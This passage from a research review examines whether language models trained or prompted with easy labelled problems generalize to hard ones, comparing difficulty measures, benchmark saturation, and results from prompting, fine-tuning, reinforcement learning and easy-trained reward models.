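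The simple ranking barely changed when Kordi and colleagues fitted it to a random quarter of the models, correlating with the full ranking at 0.998 or better. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, also scored lower as the problems became harder. But a random quarter contains the same mix of models as the whole collection, so it can't show whether the same problems will be hard for future models. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties could shift as models improve.

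### How little the measures agree

Hase and colleagues compared their measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. The correlations were fairly low, including those between human measures. An experimenter who sorts ARC by grade level will therefore get a different hard tier from one who sorts it by expert rating. Hase and colleagues concluded that researchers should repeat the experiment with several measures.

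Kordi and colleagues also compared human measures with their IRT difficulties. The table includes the three strongest positive correlations they report and some of the others.

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8k | reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | question length | 0.42 |
| MATH, level 5 | reasoning steps | −0.08 |
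| MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) | answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA, all questions collected | answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the correlations are between −0.3 and 0.3, and no measure works across datasets. The number of reasoning steps is a fair guide to what models find hard in GSM8k but useless in MATH. Answer length is the best guide in MATH, but its correlation has the wrong sign in MMLU-Pro. A caption in the paper's appendix describes the correlations for answer length as negative throughout, which conflicts with the 0.56.

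The leaderboard uses only the level 5 problems from MATH, so these correlations describe differences within the hardest level and don't show whether level 5 is harder for models than level 1. Other evidence suggests that it is, at least for early models. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy reached 15% on the easiest level when no model exceeded 6.9% overall. A measure also tends to look less informative when tested on a narrow range of problems, so the −0.08 for reasoning steps might have been higher on the full dataset.

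Some questions written for young students are hard for models. One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Kordi and colleagues found that it was among the hardest tenth of the dataset for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

One high-school statistics question in MMLU-Pro is among the hardest for models. It asks how many voters a pollster must sample for a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so the answer depends on remembering to round up. By contrast, a GPQA question with a postgraduate rating is in the easiest tenth for models. It asks for a distinctive feature of "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering", a way of depositing thin films. It may be easy because one option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", which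 nearly repeats the name.

These findings can be reconciled with another result from Hase and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as problems became harder by nearly every human measure, the exception being answer length in MMLU. A weak correlation is compatible with a clear difference in averages. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easy problems and 80% of an equal number of hard ones. With a few hundred problems in each tier, the difference would be clear, but the correlation between a problem's tier and the model's success on it would be only 0.14. Human measures can therefore identify a tier that is somewhat harder for models on average and still be poor predictors of whether a model will solve a particular problem in it.

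### Whose difficulty should define the tier?

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. If many of the "hard" problems are easy for a model and many of the "easy" ones are hard, the two tiers overlap heavily in difficulty for that model. When the tiers are about equally difficult for the model, easy labels should work about as well as hard ones, and the SGR should be near 100%, as it would be if the dataset were split at random. Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier papers, including those by Hase and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization partly for this reason. In their own training runs, on problems graded by IRT, they found less of it.

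Hase and colleagues had already argued for the opposite choice. When the two kinds of measure diverge, they consider human difficulty the more realistic and important setting, because the experiment is about problems that people struggle to label.

Their argument is the better one for choosing the hard tier. The question about the rolling ball is hard for some models, but any adult could label it, so withholding its label doesn't simulate a shortage of experts. A tier full of such questions would test whether models can overcome weaknesses that people don't share. The question about thin films is closer to what the experiment needs, since few people could label it. If a model answers it correctly after training on school science, that result is useful to a developer without access to materials scientists, even if the question was easy for the model.

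The model-based measures also require the correct answer to every problem. A developer who really lacked labels for hard problems could sort problems by grade level or question length, but not by loss or IRT difficulty. An experiment that uses loss or IRT difficulty to define its tiers therefore relies on a sorting step that would be impossible in the situation it simulates.

The objection from Kordi and colleagues does count against the broader claim that models can learn from simple problems how to solve ones that are much harder *for the models*. Results on a tier that is hard only for people can't support this claim. The claim matters because some of the problems people most want solved, such as open questions in science, are probably hard for both people and models.

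Experimenters can address both concerns by building the hard tier from problems that people get wrong, then splitting it by how hard the problems are for models. If labels on easy problems recover as much of the gap on the half that is harder for models as on the other half, the overall result doesn't come only from problems that were easy for the model. But most hard tiers are already small, and halving them widens the confidence intervals.

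Better measures of difficulty for people would help more. Most existing ones are proxies for how often people fail, so their low correlation with model difficulty may partly reflect how badly they measure human difficulty. The chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues used have ratings based on how well people do on them, and IRT could produce similar ratings for exam questions if enough people answered them. Where no such records exist, researchers can look for models that tend to fail on the problems people find hard. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2024) searched for a group of language models whose difficulty rankings best matched human judgments and based their IRT scores on that group.

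### Which hard tiers still have headroom?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them or show further progress. In an easy-to-hard experiment, saturation means that a model scores so high before training on any labels that neither easy nor hard labels can add much, though the problems may still be just as hard for people.

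GPQA Diamond has reached this point for the strongest models. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has stopped running it on new releases because of saturation. On September 1, 2026, its leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which compiles scores from other testers, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4%. If training on hard labels corrected five of nine mistakes and training on easy labels corrected four, the SGR would be 80%. One more or one fewer correction from the easy labels would change it to 100% or 60%.

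MATH is in much the same position. *MATH Level 5*, from the AI research organization Epoch AI, describes a test that uses only the 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set, because models had not yet saturated them. That reason no longer seems to hold. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which covers a 500-problem version of the dataset, reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.4%, getting 18 problems wrong. Even if all 18 were among the roughly 270 problems at levels 4 and 5, the model would have solved about 93% of those harder problems.

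Harder contest problems left models more room to improve for a while. Epoch AI's *math competitions* combines the AoPS ratings with another scale for olympiad problems. When GPT-5 was current, public models already scored above 95% on problems rated up to 5 on this combined scale, while GPT-5 solved somewhat more than two-thirds of those rated 6 to 7.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level problems with known answers, was much harder for models of that generation. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs. Only four of the six were the same in both runs, which shows how much chance affects a score on such a small test. Together, all the models tested up to then had solved nine problems, or 19%.

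Tier 4 would have made a poor hard tier even with that much room for improvement. Measuring the ceiling requires training on some hard problems and testing on others, and 48 are too few to split. GPQA has a less severe shortage. Kordi and colleagues divided the full collection into ten groups by difficulty, leaving fewer than 55 training questions in each, and the models showed no meaningful sign of learning from them. A model may therefore get half of GPQA wrong and still have no measurable headroom if there are too few hard labels to improve it.

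Errors in the hard tier's labels can also lower the ceiling on scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. The NYU post recommends treating the rate of expert agreement as the highest meaningful score, which would be 74% for the full GPQA set and somewhere between 74% and 100% for Diamond. It suggests that above that point, models mostly improve by predicting the question writers' mistakes. This effect can be substantial even in carefully made datasets. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after Epoch made the corrections.

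### Using older or smaller models

A tier that is saturated for the latest models can still have headroom for weaker ones. The scores that Vals AI lists for GPQA Diamond cover almost the whole range from guessing to near-perfect:

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% |

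Small models are not necessarily weak. Qwen 3.8 27B has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but makes about a fifth as many mistakes. An experimenter who wants headroom should therefore measure the floor and the ceiling instead of relying on a model's size. An older model will often leave more headroom than a recent small one.

For methods that need a large training set, MATH is more practical than GPQA. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, about half of them at levels 4 and 5, so there are enough hard problems to measure the ceiling and still have a large test. The 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues used are as far from saturating MATH as they were in 2024. As long as those models remain available, new training methods can be tested on them and compared with the earlier results.

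The drawback is that an older model may respond differently to easy labels than a current one does. Llama-2-70b gained 8.5 points on MMLU from ten examples, but developers have since trained models much more thoroughly to answer questions, so such examples may bring out little additional ability in a newer model. A good result with the older model is evidence about the training method at that level of ability. Testing whether the method helps a stronger model on problems that are hard for it requires a harder tier.

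Researchers can also handicap a strong model by making it answer without reasoning first. Vals AI lists Grok 4 Fast at 85.4% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 62.1% without. This lowers the floor by 23 points but may create less headroom than that, because the model loses those points by not reasoning, and training on hard labels might not make up for it.

New mathematics benchmarks are less and less likely to last a year before models saturate them, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Many newer benchmarks also lack an easy tier. Kordi and colleagues mention Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions from many fields, as a test that targets only the hardest problems. An experimenter who uses it has to take the easy problems from another dataset, so the two tiers will differ in subject and style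 as well as difficulty.

According to the same article, benchmark designers are turning to problems at and beyond the edge of human knowledge. Such problems should stay hard for longer, for both people and models. But problems that no one has solved have no expert labels to withhold, so the experiment can't be scored on them.

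## How well do models trained on easy answers solve the hard tier?

In some experiments, models trained on easy answers solve hard problems almost as well as models trained on hard answers. In others, they do no better than models with no training, or slightly worse. Three studies from 2023 to 2025 cover most of this range. The two older studies used language models that developers have since replaced, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but they still help show which features of the experiment affect the outcome.

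### School answers for college questions

In the best-known positive result, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved easy problems in the prompt of Llama-2-70b and tested it on the hard tiers of four datasets. They summarized their results as easy training covering 70% to 100% of the distance from floor to ceiling, a share called SGR.

| Dataset and difficulty measure | Hard questions | SGR with 95% interval |
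|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 1,588 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

The range of 70% to 100% covers only the estimates, not their intervals. On ARC sorted by grade level, the interval starts at 0.86, which supports the claim that easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones. The MMLU and GSM8k results suggest that easy examples help, but hard examples could still help several times as much. The StrategyQA result alone doesn't show that easy examples help on the hard tier at all. The p-values test only whether the SGR differs from zero, so they don't show how close easy examples come to matching hard ones.

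The most precise result comes from the dataset that least resembles a real labeling gap. When ARC is split by grade level, its hard tier consists of eighth-grade science questions, which most adults could label with a little reading. Llama-2-70b answered 85.9% of all ARC questions correctly without any examples. Its accuracy on the hard questions varied by at most 0.2 points under each of the three measures, whether the examples were easy, medium or hard. This is good evidence that the school grade of the examples hardly matters. The evidence about college science, where labels are scarce, is much less precise.

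The GSM8k estimate depends heavily on the floor. Llama-2-70b solved about 24% of the hard problems with easy examples and 28% with hard ones. With a floor of 5%, close to the model's zero-shot score on the whole dataset, the SGR is about 83%. If a better zero-shot prompt had raised the floor to 20%, the SGR would be 50%. The reported SGR across GSM8k problems of all difficulties was 98%, because easy examples worked at least as well as hard ones on the easier problems.

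Hase and colleagues got similar results when they changed the model or the training method, with some exceptions. On MMLU, the SGR was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With light fine-tuning on 160 problems, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but was lower on GSM8k. Linear classifiers gave less consistent results than prompting and fine-tuning.

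They also asked when a developer should prefer easy labels even if hard ones are somewhat better. They trained linear classifiers on 10 to 320 questions and assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy labels led to higher accuracy on the hard tier more often than not. In another test, they added errors to the MMLU labels, at twice the rate for college questions as for high-school ones. Easy labels worked better once 10% of them, and therefore 20% of the hard labels, were wrong. These comparisons are more useful to a developer than the SGR, because they don't require easy labels to be as good as perfect hard ones.

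### What can ten easy examples teach?

Ten high-school questions contain almost no college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned the relevant knowledge and skills from its original training text, and that the examples *elicit* them, or get the model to use them. They suggest that this works almost regardless of how hard the examples are. The model may represent internally whether a statement is true, and the examples may make it answer accordingly. It would then matter little whether the examples were about photosynthesis or quantum mechanics. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the model had memorized the test questions, which could produce a similar result.

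If the elicitation account is right, the ceiling in these experiments also comes from elicitation, since 10 or 160 college questions are too few to teach much college science. An SGR near 100% would then mean that a few easy labels elicit existing knowledge as well as a few hard labels do. It wouldn't show how much more a model could gain by learning something new from 50,000 hard labels.

A simpler explanation is that the examples only show the model the format, such as answering with one of four options. To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 trivially simple questions in the style of MMLU and 40 in the style of StrategyQA. One asks what people use to wash dishes (soap). They put ten of these questions (eight for StrategyQA) in the prompts of Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, and compared the results with those from prompts using easy or hard examples from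 the datasets themselves. If format were all that mattered, every prompt should have worked equally well. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best kind of prompt beat the others at p < 0.05.

This is decent evidence that content matters, but choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores makes a significant difference easier to find. The control also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from format. If much of it does, the SGR would stay high even if easy examples added little else, because format raises the easy-trained and hard-trained scores alike. The control is also in some tension with the elicitation account, since it relies on accuracy varying with the content of the examples, while elicitation is supposed to be largely independent of their difficulty. The two claims are compatible if dishwashing questions are too trivial to elicit much and high-school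 science questions are not.

### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from chess. Their puzzles come from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle. If the person fails, the puzzle's Elo rating rises and the person's falls, as after a game between two players. In the standard Elo system, the expected chance that the person succeeds is

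P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating) / 400))

This has the same form as the Rasch model but uses a different unit. A player rated 1300 solves half of all puzzles rated 1300 but fewer than 2% of those rated 2000. A player rated 800 solves one in a thousand puzzles rated 2000. The hard tier, which starts at 2000, is therefore far harder for people than the training puzzles, which are rated at most 1300.

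Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family, which had previously been through only their initial training on large amounts of text. Even training on puzzles rated 800 or below raised average accuracy on the whole test, but accuracy on the hard tier stayed at or slightly below the zero-shot level. If training on hard puzzles improves on the zero-shot score, the SGR is zero or less.

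In the detailed results for cutoffs of 900 and 1200, fine-tuning on easy puzzles often helped on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. The models generalized a few hundred rating points beyond their training puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. One possible reason is that easy puzzles often begin with an obvious capture or check, while hard ones may begin with a sacrifice or a quiet move. A model trained on 50,000 obvious first moves might come to favor them.

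The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for this task because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the first. That move may be easy to guess in some hard-tier puzzles. This would make the real difference in difficulty between the tiers smaller, so it can hardly explain the poor transfer.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues got different results depending on how they graded the problems. When they rated each problem by the smallest model that could reliably solve it, training on harder problems generally helped. In another experiment, they asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, turned the comparisons into Elo scores, and trained only on the easiest 30% or 50%. The models seemed to generalize very well to the rest. They warned that the scores might be noisy, which could make generalization look better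 than it is, because noisy scores leave many hard problems in the easy tier.

### Ten difficulty groups

Kordi and colleagues tested transfer between ten levels of difficulty. They used seven instruction-tuned models, four from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three from Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion. They sorted the problems in each of six datasets by IRT difficulty, which reflects how thousands of other models had done on them, and split each list into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the zero-shot score.

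The gains were largest when the training and test bins were neighbors, and they shrank as the difficulty gap widened. When the gap was wide enough, training could lower accuracy below the zero-shot score. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins, but its performance fell quickly from the sixth onward. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest bins likewise did worse on easy questions than they had before training.

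Results varied considerably by dataset. On ARC, training made little difference, whichever difficulty bin was used. On GSM8k, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly showed none. Kordi and colleagues still found the general pattern in both model families and at every size they tested.

Their design leaves out tests on the bin a model was trained on, so it has no ceiling to show how well a model trained on hard labels would do. A one-point gain on the hardest bin after training on the easiest could therefore be a failure, if hard labels would have added ten points, or nearly a full success, if they would have added one. On ARC, training on neighboring bins also gained almost nothing, so the flat results there may just mean that the models had little left to learn from such questions.

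Some of the bins are also very small. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions in each, but ARC has 117 and MuSR about 76. With 76 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points. The MuSR bins are not much larger than the GPQA bins, and training on the GPQA bins produced no measurable improvement. The conclusion is best supported on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which have hundreds of questions in each bin.

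### The distance between training and test problems

Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the examples got easier. They tested models on MMLU's college questions, using examples from high school or from the eighth- and third-grade questions in ARC. The SGR was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Taken at face value, the last figure means that ten third-grade questions can provide more than half of the benefit of college examples.

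The differences amount to only a few questions. If the headroom on the college questions was about 8.5 points, as on the whole MMLU subset, the fall from 74% to 57% is 1.4 points, or roughly nine of the 603 questions. The MMLU interval of ±0.59 for high-school examples suggests that chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Changing from MMLU to ARC changes the authors, style and mix of subjects as well as the grade, and any of these other differences could reduce transfer. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* that form alone can limit transfer. They wrote the same planning problems as ordinary text, graphs and computer code. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance on the text versions, although the same algorithm solves all three.

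Comparing difficulty gaps within a single dataset gives better evidence, and the studies that do this mostly agree. The chess models improved on puzzles moderately harder than their training puzzles but not on the hardest ones, and Kordi and colleagues found the same general pattern across their bins. Hase and colleagues, however, often found little difference between training on easy and on medium problems, possibly because their three tiers were too close in difficulty, or too mixed, to show the effect.

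### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues' first explanation is that human measures of difficulty put many problems that models find easy in the hard tier. This probably explains part of the difference, but human measures don't always give favorable results. Chess puzzle ratings also come from people, and transfer still failed there. Those ratings record how often people actually fail each puzzle, and the experiment left a wide gap between the tiers. How precisely the problems are graded and how wide the gap is may matter more than whether people or models supplied the grades.

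The starting models also differed. The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a base model, while Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which leave less for easy labels to elicit. Both results could be correct for the models tested, and the more recent kind of model is more relevant to developers now.

The baselines make the contrast between the two papers' results look larger than it is. Hase and colleagues would report a two-point improvement out of a possible two and a half as an SGR of 80%. Kordi and colleagues have no ceiling to compare it with, so the same improvement would appear only as a faint color on their chart.

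Perhaps the most important difference is the training method. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can overwrite useful abilities, while examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model significantly worse, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models before running the comparison. Some of the losses on their other datasets may also come from the unfamiliar style of the answers rather than the difficulty of the questions.

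An experiment with artificial problems shows that fine-tuning on easy examples can do harm even when the style stays the same. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty fully by using a program that generates school arithmetic problems with an exact number of operations. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned copies of it at fixed levels such as 6, 10 or 14 and tested them on problems with 2 to 20. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems made the model better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, the same pattern as in chess.

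Liu and colleagues separate two sources of error. A model may not learn the training problems well enough to solve new ones of the same kind, which is more common with hard problems and small datasets. Or it may learn them well but fail on problems harder than any it has seen, which is more common with easy training problems. More data considerably reduces the first kind of error for hard problems, but adding easy problems soon stops helping. The best training difficulty therefore rises with the size of the training set. In a test on real mathematics problems, removing the hardest 10% of the training set helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large.

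Easy labels should look best relative to hard ones when both are scarce. This fits the contrast between Hase and colleagues, who trained on 10 to 320 problems, and Burns and colleagues, who trained on up to 50,000. It doesn't explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, whose models also had little data and still transferred poorly.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives another reason why the training runs of Kordi and colleagues may have been too short. It finds that when models are fine-tuned on worked reasoning, their performance in other domains can dip before it recovers, so brief runs can substantially underestimate transfer. An ARC bin of 117 questions gave Kordi and colleagues' models only about 73 weight updates. It is unclear whether the same dip occurs between difficulty levels.

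The studies differ in all these respects at once, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes. An experiment that takes fairly little compute would help. One could prompt the instruction-tuned models with ten questions from either the easiest or the hardest of the ten IRT bins, without updating their weights. If easy examples then work nearly as well as hard ones, fine-tuning was the main problem. If neither has any effect, there was little left to elicit from the models.

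### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

None of the three studies used the main training method for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces attempts that score above the group's average.

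In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are instruction-tuned but not full reasoning models. They used MATH problems, with new difficulty levels from 1 to 5 assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model. Each model trained on a single level. The table shows accuracy on level 5, first on problems from the training collection and then on a separate test set. The spacing of the published scores implies that the training collection supplied 200 of these level 5 problems and the test set 40.

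| Training problems | 3B, training collection | 7B, training collection | 3B, test set | 7B, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 52.0% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 | 41.0% | 52.0% | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 42.5% | 54.0% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 40.0% | 56.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 46.5% (seen in training) | 64.0% (seen in training) | 47.5% | 52.5% |

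Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on hard problems transfer well to easy ones, while models trained on easy problems struggle with hard ones. They cite the 7B model, which scores 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5, but only 52% on level 5 after training on level 1. Before any training, the model scores 95.5% on level 1 and 52% on level 5. Their example therefore shows only that level 5 is harder than level 1, and is no evidence about transfer in either direction.

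The test results for the 3B model look more informative, but they depend on a suspiciously low floor. With level 5 training as the ceiling, the SGR is 40% for level 1 training and 90% for level 3, which would be a strong effect of distance. The floor is 22.5%, yet the same untrained model solved 43.5% of the larger set of level 5 problems. If its true ability is closer to the higher figure, most of the improvement disappears. Chen and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by its score on this test set, so the test labels influenced the result. For the 7B model, the floor and ceiling on the test set differ by only one question.

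A model trained with GRPO learns little from easy problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) explains, for models that handle images and text, that the model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail, because they all receive the same reward and none is above average. Chen and colleagues sampled five attempts per problem. Their 7B model solves 95.5% of level 1 problems, so if it does about as well during training as in the test, it will get all five attempts right on at least 79% of them (0.955⁵) and learn nothing from those labels.

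If a model's score on the hard tier stays flat after reinforcement learning, the model may have learned something from the easy tier that doesn't carry over, or it may have learned almost nothing because it could already solve the easy problems. Experimenters can tell which by also measuring improvement on new easy problems. A stronger model needs a harder "easy" tier to learn from, but people must still be able to supply the labels.

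Two other experiments from 2026 used reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty, with contrasting results. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison on MATH with 2,000 training problems per level. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.4% after training on level 3, 73.0% after level 4 and 73.7% after level 5. The test covered 500 problems from all levels, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only six to seven problems, and the average could hide a larger difference on the hardest ones.

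*Chart-RL* (2026), on answering questions about charts, found a much bigger effect. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. Accuracy on the easy training tasks quickly reached about 90% and stayed there, as one would expect if most of them had stopped providing a training signal. Accuracy on the hard tasks started at 20% and kept improving.

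Grading problems by how often the model itself succeeds adds another source of error. According to *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), difficulty labels based on the usual 8 to 16 attempts per problem reach an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 attempts. A hard tier chosen this way will include many problems on which the model was just unlucky. The same paper finds that training does improve performance on problems that earlier work had described as almost unlearnable, but at about a third of the rate for learnable problems. Short training runs on such a tier will therefore underestimate the ceiling and make easy labels look better by comparison than they are.

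## How well do reward models and truth probes trained on easy problems judge the hard tier?

The experiments described so far train a model to produce answers. Others train a judge, which only has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and can be used to select or reward another model's answers. These experiments have used reward models, which score written solutions, and truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activations.

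### Why judging might transfer better than solving

It is often easier to check an answer than to find one. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one in a large network can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route takes a single pass along it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trains reward models on this checking task and defines what a judge has to achieve. A reward model *r* is a verifier with margin δ if, for every problem *x*, it scores each correct response *y⁺* at least δ higher than each incorrect response *y⁻*:

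r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ

The definition does not require the model to be able to write *y⁺* itself, so the paper argues that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate.

A judge trained on easy problems may work on harder ones because, as Sun and colleagues note, a complex solution can often be checked one step at a time. A level 5 problem in MATH may require the solver to find an unusual combination of steps, but many of those steps, such as solving an equation or converting units, also occur in level 2 problems. The judge only has to notice when a step is wrong.

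Mathematical arguments are harder to check than routes. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first mistake in models' solutions, mostly to competition problems. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions. Judging solutions to the hardest problems may therefore require much of the ability needed to solve them.

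### Scoring the outcome or every step

Sun and colleagues built their reward models from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, and trained them on levels 1 to 3 of MATH. They compared three types:

- An *outcome reward model* learns from whether a solution's final answer is correct. The training examples came from sampling 32 solutions to each easy problem and comparing their answers with the key.
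- A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps and estimates the probability that each step is correct.
- A combined model learns from both kinds of label.

In the PRM800K dataset, people labeled the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4. For the ChatGPT solutions in the MetaMath dataset, an automatic method, Math-Shepherd, labeled the steps by estimating how likely each one is to lead to the correct final answer.

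A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the experimenters have to combine the scores, for instance by multiplying them. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a product of about 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.10, the product falls to about 0.08, so one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The outcome and process models were each more accurate at the task they were trained on. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, the outcome model correctly classified 71.7% of finished solutions and 64.3% of steps, while the process model correctly classified 63.5% of finished solutions and 80.4% of steps. The combined model did well on both, with 74.4% of finished solutions and 79.8% of steps. The outcome model also agreed more often with the process model than with the answer key, which suggests that it had partly learned to check steps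 without training on step labels. These percentages mix problems of different levels, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lose on the hard tier.

### Weighted voting

The reward model was first used to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Majority voting has a model answer a question many times and picks the most common answer. Weighted voting also weights each attempt by the reward model's score for it.

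In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to walk down a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. Of the sampled solutions, 139 treated hours and seconds as the same unit and gave 36 meters, while 99 gave the correct 10 meters. Majority voting would pick 36, but weighted voting picks 10 because the reward model's scores add up to 23.7 for the correct solutions and 11.3 for the wrong ones.

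Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and Sun and colleagues reported a larger advantage on harder problems. They concluded that judges generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. Their best result from selecting among solutions was 52.5% on the whole test, with a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 attempts per problem. Majority voting among 256 attempts by a model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0%.

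This is good evidence that an easy-trained judge remains useful on hard problems, but weaker evidence that judging transfers *better* than solving, because a judge has more room to help on hard problems. The correct answer to an easy problem has often won the majority vote already, so the judge can't add anything, while the correct answer to a hard problem is more likely to be present but outvoted, as in the hallway example. The comparison also doesn't include a judge trained on hard problems, so we can't tell what share of that judge's benefit easy labels deliver.

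For many level 5 problems, no judge could have picked a correct solution, because none of the samples was correct, however many were drawn. The judge generalized best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability.

More encouragingly, a reward model with 7 billion parameters improved the choices of a solver with 34 billion. If this holds more generally, a judge can be smaller than the model it supervises.

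### Reinforcement learning on unanswered questions

Sun and colleagues also used the judge to reward a model during training. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llemma model on easy solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. Their two main algorithms were PPO and DPO. PPO has the model write solutions throughout training and adjusts it according to their scores. DPO trains the model to prefer the better-scoring of two solutions to the same question. The reward could include a check of the final answer for easy questions, but for hard ones it came only from the easy-trained process reward model.

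With MetaMath data, overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, and the paper's abstract highlights the second figure as the result of human supervision on easy problems only. The percentages in the results imply that the test has 238 easy and 262 hard problems, which makes it possible to count the problems behind each score:

| Reinforcement learning (MetaMath, 7B) | Levels 1–3, of 238 | Levels 4–5, of 262 | All 500 |
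|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 (44.1%) | 39 (14.9%) | 144 (28.8%) |
| PPO, easy questions, answer check only | 121 (50.8%) | 40 (15.3%) | 161 (32.2%) |
| PPO, all questions, easy answers and judge | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 170 (34.0%) |
| DPO, easy questions, easy answers and judge | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 170 (34.0%) |
| DPO, all questions, easy answers and judge | 118 (49.6%) | 28 (10.7%) | 146 (29.2%) |
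| DPO, all questions, all answers and judge | 114 (47.9%) | 32 (12.2%) | 146 (29.2%) |

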